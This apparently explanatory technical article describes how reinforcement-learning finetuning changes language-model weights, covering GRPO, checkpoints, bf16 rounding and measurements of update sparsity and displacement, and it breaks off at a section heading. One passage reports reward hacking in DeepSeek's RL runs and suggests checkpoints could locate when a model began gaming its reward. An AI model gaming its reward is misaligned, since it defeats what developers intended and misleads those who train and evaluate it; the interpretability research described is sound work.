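# How reinforcement-learning finetuning changes the weights of language models, and what intermediate checkpoints show

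## What is RL finetuning, and what does a checkpoint record?

Reinforcement-learning (RL) finetuning is a late stage of training a language model. The model answers a set of prompts, a program or a second model scores the answers, and training then adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use RL finetuning to make models better at mathematics, programming and following instructions. It can change a model's behaviour a great deal while changing the numbers inside the model very little.

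A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. To do this, it represents the text as lists of numbers, which each layer multiplies by matrices. Each entry in these matrices is one of the model's weights. In most current models, a layer has four matrices for attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and three for the MLP, which works on each position separately. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million weights, and a "7B" model has about seven billion in all.

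### The training stages and the "before" of each

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Two shorter stages continue this training, the first on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the second on long documents. These three stages produce a base model, which continues text fluently but often fails to do what a user asks. Producing the 32-billion-weight base model took about 47 days, and all the later stages together took about nine.

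Supervised finetuning (SFT) comes next. The developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the model with weights $\theta$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which falls as the model gives each token of the example a higher probability. Then comes direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains the model to favour the better one over the worse one. For Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons at length before it answers, the better answers came from a 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model and the worse ones from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights. Further SFT on the better answers alone made the model worse, while the contrast between good and bad answers improved it.

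RL is the last stage of training. Most of the research on weight changes concerns RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from an automatic check. Olmo 3's mathematics verifier compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0, and its code verifier runs the program against test cases. Open-ended chat has no such check, so a language model gives the response a score between 0 and 1.

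Measuring what a training stage did requires the model from the start of that stage. This is usually the base model for SFT and the SFT model for DPO. For RL it varies, because developers sometimes skip stages. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by RL directly from a base model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) pairs several public RL models with their starting points. The table below combines three of those pairs with two from Olmo 3.

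| Model after RL | Checkpoint before RL | Stages already complete |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3 base | pretraining |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero 7B | Olmo 3 Base 7B | pretraining |
| deepseek-math-7b-rl | deepseek-math-7b-instruct | pretraining, SFT |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | Eurus-2-7b-sft | pretraining, SFT |
| Olmo 3 Think | its own DPO checkpoint | pretraining, SFT, DPO |

Choosing the wrong "before" checkpoint spoils the measurement. Subtracting the Olmo 3 base model from Olmo 3 Think, for example, gives the combined changes from SFT, DPO and RL. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, explains that the Instruct variant starts from the Think line's SFT model, so its "before" is already a reasoning model. Isolating the effect of RL is even harder for DeepSeek-R1, the successor of R1-Zero. Its training began with SFT on a small set of conversational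 examples, followed by RL, more SFT and a second round of RL. Only checkpoints from inside that pipeline could separate the two rounds of RL.

Papers also differ in what they count as RL. Mukherjee and colleagues include DPO, but in DPO the model does not write new answers as it trains, which matters for some explanations of why RL changes the weights so little.

### One step of RL

RL researchers call the model a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, which is a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The most common algorithm in this literature is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and the model writes four answers. Two end in 102, one in 96 and one in 112. A verifier gives the two correct answers a reward of 1 and the other two a reward of 0.

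GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, a number for how much better an answer did than the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. In this example the mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The correct answers get an advantage of $(1-0.5)/0.5 = +1$ and the wrong ones get $-1$. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) compares rewards with predictions from a second network, which must be trained and is often about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

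Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If only one of the four answers had been right, the mean would be 0.25, the standard deviation about 0.43, and the correct answer's advantage about +1.73. With one correct answer out of sixteen, that advantage would be about +3.87. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the division to avoid this extra weighting. They also discarded groups in which every answer has the same reward, because all the advantages in such a group are zero and the model has nothing to learn from it.

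The next job is to find the change in the weights that raises the expected reward. For one prompt that quantity is $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, and so

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

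This is the policy gradient. It is an average over answers that the model itself produces, so a handful of samples is enough for a rough estimate. Subtracting a fixed baseline from the reward leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to one, and it makes the estimate less noisy. GRPO puts the advantage in the reward's place. Leaving aside how the algorithm weights long and short answers, the gradient for the four answers is

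$$\tfrac14\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1) + \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_3) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_4)\big].$$

A step in this direction makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a correct answer contains a muddled line of working, the step reinforces that line too. Training can separate the useful tokens from the rest only by using many samples over many prompts.

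SFT follows a gradient of the same form. *DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO as one formula, $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ times a coefficient. The methods differ in where the text comes from and in the coefficient. SFT uses text from a fixed dataset and a coefficient that is always 1, while GRPO uses text generated by the current model and a coefficient that can be negative.

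An optimizer then uses the gradient to change each weight. The usual optimizer is Adam, which scales each weight's step using running averages of its past gradients. The learning rate, which developers set in advance, controls the overall scale of the steps. It was one millionth for the *DeepSeekMath* model and three millionths for R1-Zero. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that in stable training, Adam moves a weight by at most about the learning rate in one step, whether its gradient is large or small.

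A real run repeats this thousands of times. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. Generating the answers takes the most compute, and separate machines usually do it. For Olmo 3 Think, which has 32 billion weights, 20 groups of processors generated answers while 8 updated the weights.

Ratio clipping is one of two devices that keep the policy from moving too far. The R1-Zero run generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, with one update per batch, so by the last batch the weights had already changed 15 times since the model wrote the answers. For each token, the algorithm divides the current probability by the probability at the time of writing. Once that ratio leaves the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ in the direction the advantage favours, the token adds nothing more to the gradient. With $\varepsilon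 = 0.2$, a token in a correct answer that began at a probability of 0.50 gets no further push beyond 0.60. Some settings are very loose, such as the $\varepsilon = 10$ used in the first RL round of DeepSeek-R1. This puts the lower limit at $-9$, which has no effect because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative.

The other device is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. The penalty is $\beta$ times the divergence between the current policy and a reference policy, often the model as it was when RL began. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04, and the R1-Zero run set it to 0.001. The R1-Zero run also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without tying it to its starting point. Olmo 3 has no KL penalty.

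### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one training step, and an intermediate checkpoint is one saved before training ends. Because a checkpoint is a complete working model, a researcher can run it on any prompt to see how the model behaved at that step. It doesn't contain the answers, rewards or gradients that led up to it.

The weight difference, $\Delta W$, is the later weights minus the earlier weights, for one matrix or for the whole model. Some researchers, among them Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, call it a task vector. Take a tiny matrix before and after training:

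$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2.03 & 1 \\ 1 & 2.04 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.03 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Two of the four weights are unchanged, so the update sparsity is 50%. The size of a matrix here is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm is 0.05 for $\Delta W$ and about 3.16 for $W_0$. The relative displacement is the first norm divided by the second, about 1.6%.

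Singular value decomposition (SVD) describes a matrix's shape. It writes the matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, each of them a single column pattern multiplied by a single row pattern, in order of size. For the starting matrix,

$$W_0 = 3\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The sizes, 3 and 1, are the singular values. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank, and a matrix is close to low-rank when a few singular values are much larger than the rest. Keeping only the largest pieces gives the best low-rank approximation.

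Sparsity and rank measure different things. The $\Delta W$ above leaves half the weights unchanged, yet it has full rank, with singular values of 0.04 and 0.03. If training had instead added 0.025 to all four entries, the displacement would still be 1.6%, but every weight would have changed and $\Delta W$ would have rank 1.

All of this also depends on how the computer stores the weights. The fp32 format uses 32 bits for each weight, and bf16 uses 16. A bf16 number is in effect an fp32 number rounded to its upper 16 bits, which is how *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019) emulated it, and it keeps two to three significant decimal digits. As Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) stress in *The Path Not Taken*, the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers grows with the size of the number, so a large weight needs a larger update than a small one before its stored value changes.

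Training in 16 bits alone would lose many small updates to rounding. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) proposed the standard remedy, which is to keep a master copy of the weights in fp32. The optimizer updates this copy, and at every step the software rounds it to 16 bits for the network's computations. In the paper's test on a Mandarin speech model, which used fp16, a related 16-bit format, training with a master copy matched full fp32 training, while updating the 16-bit weights directly reduced accuracy by 80% in relative terms.

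The number of weights that appear to change depends on whether one compares the fp32 master copy or the bf16 copy. For example, the next bf16 number above 1/64 (0.015625) is about 0.015747. If a weight starts at exactly 1/64 and each step adds 0.000003, the master copy changes at once, but the bf16 copy stays the same for 20 steps and jumps to the next number on the 21st. In *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), a single RL update changed under 1% of a model's bf16 weights but nearly all of its fp32 master weights. Most public checkpoints are in bf16, including all the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined.

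### From two checkpoints to a series

With one checkpoint from before RL and one from after, a researcher can compute the net change in the weights, but cannot recover the order of the changes, how quickly they built up, or any that were later reversed. Mukherjee and colleagues found such reversals in a model trained with PRIME, an RL algorithm that also rewards intermediate steps of reasoning. About 8% of the weights received updates during training that cancelled out by the end, so those weights look unchanged in a before-and-after comparison.

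A series of checkpoints shows much of how the weights changed during training, though it misses any change that reverses between two saves. In the R1-Zero run, the developers doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and accuracy and answer length both jumped. At another point in training, the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often while rechecking its work. The first and last weights alone give a single $\Delta W$ that combines the changes from these episodes with those from the rest of the 10,400 steps. With checkpoints from before and after each episode, we can examine which weights changed at the time and whether they were already changing.

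Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network computes internally, have good reason to want that answer, because RL now shapes much of how models reason. R1-Zero had no SFT, and its average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL, while its answers grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches. RL can also produce unwanted behaviour such as reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. DeepSeek saw this in its own runs. It kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training because large-scale RL tended to exploit them, and it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second RL round because longer exposure could lead to hacking.

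When RL finetuning changes only a model's weights, all of its effects, good or bad, are contained in the difference $\Delta W$ between the weights before and after finetuning. $\Delta W$ is therefore an obvious place to look for the cause of a learned trick. If the developers also saved intermediate checkpoints, a researcher can find when the model started to game its reward and compare the weights before and after that point.

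## How many weights does RL change, and how far do they move?

After RL finetuning, most of a model's stored weights have the same value as before, or very nearly the same. Mukherjee and colleagues compared public checkpoints from before and after RL, weight by weight. They treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, a margin that allows for limited numerical precision. For a model with $n$ weights, the update sparsity is then

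$$1 - \frac{\text{number of weights that changed by more than } 0.00001}{n}.$$

In each of the ten pairs in the paper's main table, at least 68.5% of the weights counted as unchanged. The last column below, from the appendix, gives the same count with a tolerance a thousand times smaller, which is small enough to detect practically every change in a bf16 file.

| Algorithm | Model after training | Unchanged (tolerance 0.00001) | Unchanged (tolerance 0.00000001) |
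|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | deepseek-math-7b-rl | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% | – |
| PPO | math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| PRIME | Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 70B | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| KTO | Eurus-7b-kto | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| KTO | Llama-3-Base-8B-SFT-KTO | 81.2% | – |
| ORPO | mistral-orpo-beta | 76.9% | 73.2% |
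| SimPO | Llama-3 8B SimPO | 86.5% | 79.5% |

KTO, ORPO and SimPO are related to DPO and, like it, learn from a fixed set of answers. The two highest shares of unchanged weights come from DPO and KTO. For GRPO, PPO and PRIME, which are RL in the narrower sense, the share ranges from 68.5% to 86.0%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has the highest share in this group, even though it was trained for thousands of RL steps straight from a base model.

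The appendix includes one further model, mistral-orpo-alpha, with only 53.2% of its weights unchanged at the usual tolerance, so the table's 68.5% minimum doesn't hold for every model measured. The SimPO labels for Llama-3 also conflict. The main table lists 86.5% for the Instruct version, while the appendix lists 86.5% for the Base version and 76.4% for Instruct.

SFT changed far more of the weights than RL did. In three pairs, two from the Tülu 3 family of open models and one from Eurus-2, only 6% to 15% of the weights stayed the same. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that RL updates a small subnetwork and leaves the rest of the model effectively unchanged. They wrote that about 70% of the weights in their PRIME run stayed "untouched throughout the entire training process". Later measurements support the contrast with SFT, but not the claim that RL leaves most weights untouched.

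### Two tests for an unchanged weight

A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 works poorly for bf16 numbers because they are unevenly spaced. Near 0.001, neighbouring numbers are about 0.0000076 apart, so if RL moves a weight to the next bf16 number, the test counts it as unchanged even though the stored value has changed. Closer to zero, the gaps are smaller still, and the test can miss a move across several of them. Above about 0.002, neighbouring numbers are at least 0.000015 apart, so the test detects every change.

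The size of the error therefore depends on how many small weights a model has. For deepseek-math-7b-rl, it is less than half a percentage point. For math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl, comparing the same two files under the stricter tolerance lowers the unchanged share from 80.8% to 52.5%. So 28% of this model's weights changed too little for the first test to detect, and all of those weights must be smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude.

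Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed margin with a relative one. Their test counts a weight as unchanged if its old value $w$ and new value $w'$ satisfy

$$|w' - w| \le 0.001 \times \max(|w|, |w'|).$$

Any two different bf16 numbers differ by more than 0.39% of the larger one, unless they are extremely close to zero. The test's 0.1% tolerance is smaller than this gap, so the test effectively checks whether the stored values are identical.

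With this test, 36.3% to 91.7% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. The table below shows ten of the fifteen pairs. The last column gives figures from Wu and colleagues, who examined three of the same pairs with the fixed tolerance.

| Model before | Model after | Method | Unchanged (bf16-aware) | Unchanged (fixed tolerance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 2.8% | 2.8% |
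| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO | 53.8% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B | GRPO | 45.5% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | NV-ProRL | GRPO | 38.4% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | NV-ProRL-v2 | REINFORCE++ | 36.3% | – |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 0.6% | – |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | GRPO | 69.5% | – |
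| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B SFT | SFT | 18.8% | – |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B RL | GRPO | 68.3% | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL-A3B | GRPO | 91.7% | – |

The two UniReason models make the best comparison of SFT with RL because they share a base model, were both trained on mathematics, and score similarly on it. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while RL left 68.3% unchanged.

The two tests differ by 24 points for DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model, and by 25 points for DeepCoder. The fixed tolerance would produce a gap in this direction, but probably not one this large. Miahi and Belilovsky found that 95% of the weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model of the same family and size as DeepScaleR, were larger than 0.0016. If DeepScaleR's weights are similar, only about 6% are small enough for the fixed test to miss a change. Some other difference between the two measurements must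 also contribute, perhaps which matrices each team counted.

High sparsity also doesn't prove that a model went through RL. Wu and colleagues found that 60.4% of the weights were unchanged in an SFT model, MiniMath, compared with 46.5% in an RL model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-GPG. Model size doesn't reliably predict sparsity either. A smaller share of weights changed in Tülu 3 70B than in Tülu 3 8B under either tolerance, but Zhu and colleagues reported higher sparsity in a 4B model than in a 14B one (79.3% against 68.3%). These runs also differed in length, and longer training tends to change more weights.

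### How rounding hides an update

Even a perfect test of the stored values would not show how many weights the optimizer had updated, because an update can be too small to change the stored value. Suppose a weight starts at 0.0200195, the bf16 number closest to 0.02, and each training step adds 0.000001 to it, at a learning rate of one millionth. The next bf16 number up is 0.0201416, about 0.000122 away. The stored value changes only when the weight passes the midpoint, 0.000061 above the start, which takes about 61 steps.

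With an fp32 master copy, the steps add up, and the stored bf16 value changes at step 62. If training ends at step 61, the bf16 checkpoint has exactly the starting value, even though the optimizer moved the weight in the same direction 61 times.

Without a master copy, the optimizer adds 0.000001 to 0.0200195 and the result rounds back to 0.0200195. The next step starts from the same value, so updates this small never change the weight, however long training lasts.

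To see how common this is, one needs to know how big the optimizer's steps are. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, $\hat m$ for the gradient and $\hat v$ for the squared gradient, and with a learning rate $\eta$ its step has size

$$|\Delta w| \approx \eta\,\frac{|\hat m|}{\sqrt{\hat v}}.$$

If the gradient is constant, the ratio is 1 and the step equals the learning rate. If the gradient keeps changing sign, $\hat m$ stays close to zero and the steps are smaller. A ratio well above 1 requires a long run of small gradients followed by large ones, because $\hat v$ averages over more steps than $\hat m$ and so responds more slowly. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that the ratio can't exceed 10 with Adam's default settings in PyTorch. It peaked at 6.57 on a sequence of gradients they designed to maximize it.

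A single step usually has to be at least about 1/256 of a weight's size to change its bf16 value. So if the step size equals the learning rate $\eta$, only weights smaller than about $256\eta$ change in one step. At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, this cutoff is 0.00077. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, the median weight was between 0.0098 and 0.0177, and 95% to 98% of weights were above the cutoff. Even at Adam's theoretical maximum step size of $10\eta$, the cutoff would be 0.0077, still below the median in every model.

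They then trained the five models, which had between 0.5 and 7 billion weights, with GRPO for 400 steps on mathematics problems. About 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next, and the share never fell below 98%. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but rounding to bf16 hid almost all of the resulting updates.

This 99% applies to a single step. The figures for whole runs are much lower because updates too small to change the bf16 weights accumulate in the master copy, and different weights cross to a new bf16 value at different times. Miahi and Belilovsky confirmed that few weights change per step under this standard set-up. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with fp32 master weights, more than 99.4% of the bf16 weights stayed the same at each step while the model's accuracy rose.

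Zhu and colleagues tested the rounding explanation by raising the learning rate, so that updates too small to show up in bf16 would become large enough to appear. Most of the sparsity disappeared. A higher learning rate also moves the weights further, so this experiment can't separate the effects of rounding and extra movement. The result is still evidence against the idea that most weights have a gradient of zero, because a zero gradient produces no update at any learning rate.

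Storing the weights in fp32 is a cleaner test. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), as cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that most of the sparsity disappears in fp32, while task performance does not improve. The high share of unchanged weights therefore seems to result more from the number format than from what the model learns.

But rounding can't produce sparsity over a long run unless the total movement is also small. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that low precision alone does not explain why some weights visibly change and others don't, because their training software keeps optimizer states in fp32. They infer that RL updates are consistently concentrated in certain parts of the weight matrices.

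R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003. If every step had moved a weight by the full learning rate in the same direction, the weight would have moved by about 0.031, which is more than the size of a typical weight. A net movement of 0.000061, or 0.2% of that distance, is enough to change the stored value of our weight of 0.02. Yet 86% of the weights counted as unchanged. If DeepSeek kept a master copy, as is standard, then for most weights the steps must have been much smaller than the learning rate or must have largely cancelled out.

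### Training without a master copy

In some training runs, rounding permanently erases updates. This can happen by accident when a developer loads a model in bf16 and turns on the trainer's mixed-precision option, which is a common default according to *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026). The optimizer then updates the bf16 weights directly, with no fp32 master copy.

To measure the effect, Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with SFT and DPO at three learning rates, each with and without a master copy. Each run had 600 steps, and both versions used the same data and random seed. The table shows the largest displacement each run reached.

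| Method | Learning rate | Unchanged, with master copy | Unchanged, without | Relative displacement, with master copy | Relative displacement, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.0000005 | 0% | 99% | 0.0013 | 0.00019 |
| SFT | 0.000005 | 0% | 90% | 0.0060 | 0.0039 |
| SFT | 0.00005 | 0% | 36% | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| DPO | 0.0000005 | 0% | 99% | 0.00032 | 0.000023 |
| DPO | 0.000005 | 0% | 91% | 0.0029 | 0.00059 |
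| DPO | 0.00005 | 0% | 37% | 0.030 | 0.017 |

Without a master copy, 36% to 99% of the weights were frozen, depending on the learning rate. With other random seeds, the frozen share at the highest rate reached 46%. These shares agree well with the rounding rule. Under that rule, weights above roughly 0.013 to 0.026 should freeze at the highest learning rate. The median weight in this model is 0.0114, so somewhat less than half of the weights should freeze.

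The lost updates also reduce how far the weights move overall. At the lowest learning rate, DPO with a master copy moved the weights 14 times as far as DPO without one.

These results show that comparisons between SFT and RL can be misleading. In the run with the lowest learning rate and no master copy, SFT left 99% of the weights unchanged, a larger share than for any RL model in the earlier tables. Comparing that model with an RL model trained with a master copy would suggest that SFT makes sparser changes than RL, but the difference would come from the training software and the learning rate.

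Shiromani also ran GRPO on school mathematics problems, keeping an fp32 master copy of the weights, at learning rates of 1e-6, 3e-6 and 1e-5. After 150 steps, the share of fp32 weights that had not changed was 0.00% in all three runs. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that RL leaves a large part of the network unchanged, although the model was small and the runs were short.

When Shiromani repeated the SFT and DPO experiments on Qwen2.5-7B with a master copy of the weights, just over 4% of the weights kept their exact starting values. These were in the rows of the vocabulary matrices for tokens that the model doesn't use.

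### Relative displacement by training stage

Relative displacement measures how far the weights moved as a whole. This is more useful than counting how many changed, and it needs no cutoff for what counts as a change. Shiromani computed it for stages of Olmo 3 7B and for other public models with seven or eight billion weights. Each stage starts from the checkpoint just before it, and the pretraining rows cover two long stretches of training that end at the finished base model.

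| Stage | Number measured | Relative displacement | Identical bf16 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 2 | 0.37–0.38 | 0% |
| SFT | 2 | 0.15–0.16 | 1% |
| RL-Zero (RL from the base model) | 5 | 0.0006–0.0015 | 53–72% |
| RL after DPO | 3 | 0.0007–0.0011 | 61–79% |
| DPO | 4 | 0.0004–0.0014 | 26–79% |

The SFT stages moved the weights by about 15% of their norm. The RL-Zero runs moved them by 0.06% to 0.15%, at least a hundred times less.

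These distances explain much of the sparsity. A weight that starts exactly on a bf16 number must move by at least 0.2% to 0.4% of its size before its stored value changes. If an RL-Zero run changed every weight by the same 0.15%, the saved bf16 model would be identical to the starting model. In practice some weights move by more than this, especially small ones, since Adam's steps have about the same absolute size for small and large weights. SFT's 15% change is far above the threshold, so nearly every stored value changes.

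Rounding barely affects the displacement. Shiromani showed this by repeating the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and smaller model from the Allen Institute, from its public SFT checkpoint with its published recipe. The two repeats had displacements of 0.000859 and 0.000855 in fp32, and the public bf16 model's was 0.000852, less than 1% below either. Rounding the repeats to bf16 made 47.8% and 47.9% of their weights identical to the starting model's, close to the public model's 47.9%. The small changes that rounding removes are roughly balanced in the total by those it enlarges to a full gap between adjacent bf16 values.

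It also follows that sparsity is at best a rough guide to distance. The DPO stage of Zephyr, a 7B chat model, left 26% of the stored weights identical, while an Olmo 3 RL-Zero run on code left 53% identical. The Olmo run changed a smaller share of the weights but had a slightly larger displacement, 0.0015 compared with 0.0014.

Displacement is a single number for billions of weights, so it can't show whether the movement is concentrated in a few places. It also depends on the training recipe, not only the method. In Shiromani's runs with a master copy, SFT moved the weights 4.1, 2.1 and 1.2 times as far as DPO at the three learning rates, with the same number of steps. In the Olmo 3 models, the SFT stages moved the weights roughly 180 to 390 times as far as the DPO stages that followed them. Most of that larger gap probably comes from how long and how aggressively the developers trained each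 stage. The GRPO runs used different data and fewer steps, so they can't be compared as closely.

The claim that RL moves weights only slightly holds up under all these checks. As developers currently run it, RL shifts a model's weights by around a thousandth of their norm, far less than a typical SFT stage does. However, training reached nearly all the weights in the experiments that examined gradients or fp32 weights, which contradicts the claim that RL leaves most of them untouched.

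## Where in the network do the changes fall?

RL changes weights throughout the network. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the share of unchanged weights in each layer and each type of matrix, for a DPO model and for the PRIME model, and found similar shares almost everywhere. The exception was the normalization layers, which hardly changed. These layers rescale the numbers passing between other layers and contain a tiny fraction of the weights.

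Wu and colleagues found much the same in 7B models. They also examined the embedding matrix, which turns each input token into a list of numbers, and the output head, which turns the last layer's numbers into a score for every possible next token. RL changed few weights in either. In the layers between them, the amount of change did not depend on depth. SFT also left the embedding matrix nearly unchanged but changed the output head substantially.

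Two of these exceptions may have simple explanations. The embedding matrix has one row per token, and a row gets a gradient only when its token appears in the text, so many rows get no gradient when the model trains only on mathematics. Normalization weights usually start pretraining at 1, where bf16 numbers are far apart. A weight still near 1 must move by at least 0.002 before its stored value changes, which takes about 2,000 steps in the same direction at a learning rate of one millionth. RL could therefore change these weights by amounts too small to appear in a bf16 checkpoint.

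### Which matrices move furthest?

In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) measured how far each matrix moved in a GRPO run and an SFT run that they matched as closely as they could. Both runs started from OLMo 2 7B Instruct and used the same school-level mathematics questions, batch sizes and random seed. The GRPO run trained the model on its own answers, while the SFT run used answers from DeepSeek-R1. They saved 20 checkpoints from each run and computed a normalized Frobenius norm of the weight difference for the four attention matrices and three MLP matrices in every layer.

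Both methods changed the query and key matrices most, especially in the middle layers. SFT also changed the MLP matrices more in the middle layers than in the early ones.

In attention, each position in the text computes a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much information the first takes from the second. That information is the second position's value, and the output projection adds the result back into the model's running representation of the text. Rajani and colleagues therefore suggest that GRPO teaches the model to attend to different tokens, such as those stating an assumption at the start of a solution, while the information it passes along stays much the same.

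However, the differences between matrices were small. The colour scale of their GRPO plot runs from 0.00105 to 0.00140, so the largest changes were only about a third bigger than the smallest. This fits the even spread that Mukherjee and colleagues found. Rajani and colleagues also caution that such differences need to exceed the random variation between seeds, and that their starting model had already been through RLVR.

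For SFT the scale runs from 0.04 to 0.07, roughly 40 to 50 times higher than for GRPO. The SFT learning rate was also 50 times higher (0.00005 against 0.000001), which alone could explain why SFT changed the weights so much more. The rates differed because GRPO became unstable at higher rates and SFT learned little at lower ones.

The matrices rank differently by the share of their weights that changed. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models that all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and their figures for layer 13 can be used to estimate roughly what share of each matrix changed. If two runs each change a random share $p$ of a matrix, the weights changed by both make up $p/(2-p)$ of those changed by either. They give this chance value as 0.467 for the value matrix, so $p$ is about 64%. The same calculation gives about 60% for the query matrix, 58% for the key matrix and 54%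 for the output projection, so RL changed a larger share of the value matrix than of the query or key matrix.

The different measures probably explain some of this disagreement, because a matrix with many small weights ranks higher by number of changed bf16 values than by norm. The models and training data also differed. The claim that RL mainly changes queries and keys therefore rests on one model and one measure.

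### Freezing experiments

Rajani and colleagues next tested whether training could be limited to the matrices that changed most. They did this only with SFT, to save compute. In one experiment, they trained only the query and key matrices. In another, they froze the middle-layer MLPs, where earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge, to try to protect that knowledge from SFT. The table shows accuracy on six benchmarks.

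| Benchmark | Before training | Full SFT | SFT with middle MLPs frozen | SFT on queries and keys only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 35% | 42% | 42% | 34% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80% | 56% | 64% | 78% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 27% | 25% | 36% | 26% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62% | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 18% | 18% | 15% | 11% |
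| IFEval (following instructions, per prompt) | 68% | 33% | 36% | 26% |

Training only the query and key matrices removed the gain on MATH-500, and most other scores were lower than with full SFT. These matrices change the most, but training them alone was not enough to reproduce what SFT achieves, at least with these settings.

Freezing the MLPs kept the gain on MATH-500 and raised the GPQA score above that of the original model. It didn't restore the MMLU score, as it should have if SFT had damaged the model's knowledge by overwriting facts in those MLPs. Rajani and colleagues call the results inconclusive. The experiments also don't show whether GRPO could work by training only the queries and keys.

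In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) found that training remained effective when they restricted it to any single group of matrices. They conclude that where updates normally fall doesn't show which matrices can be trained effectively on their own.

### Stripes inside the matrices

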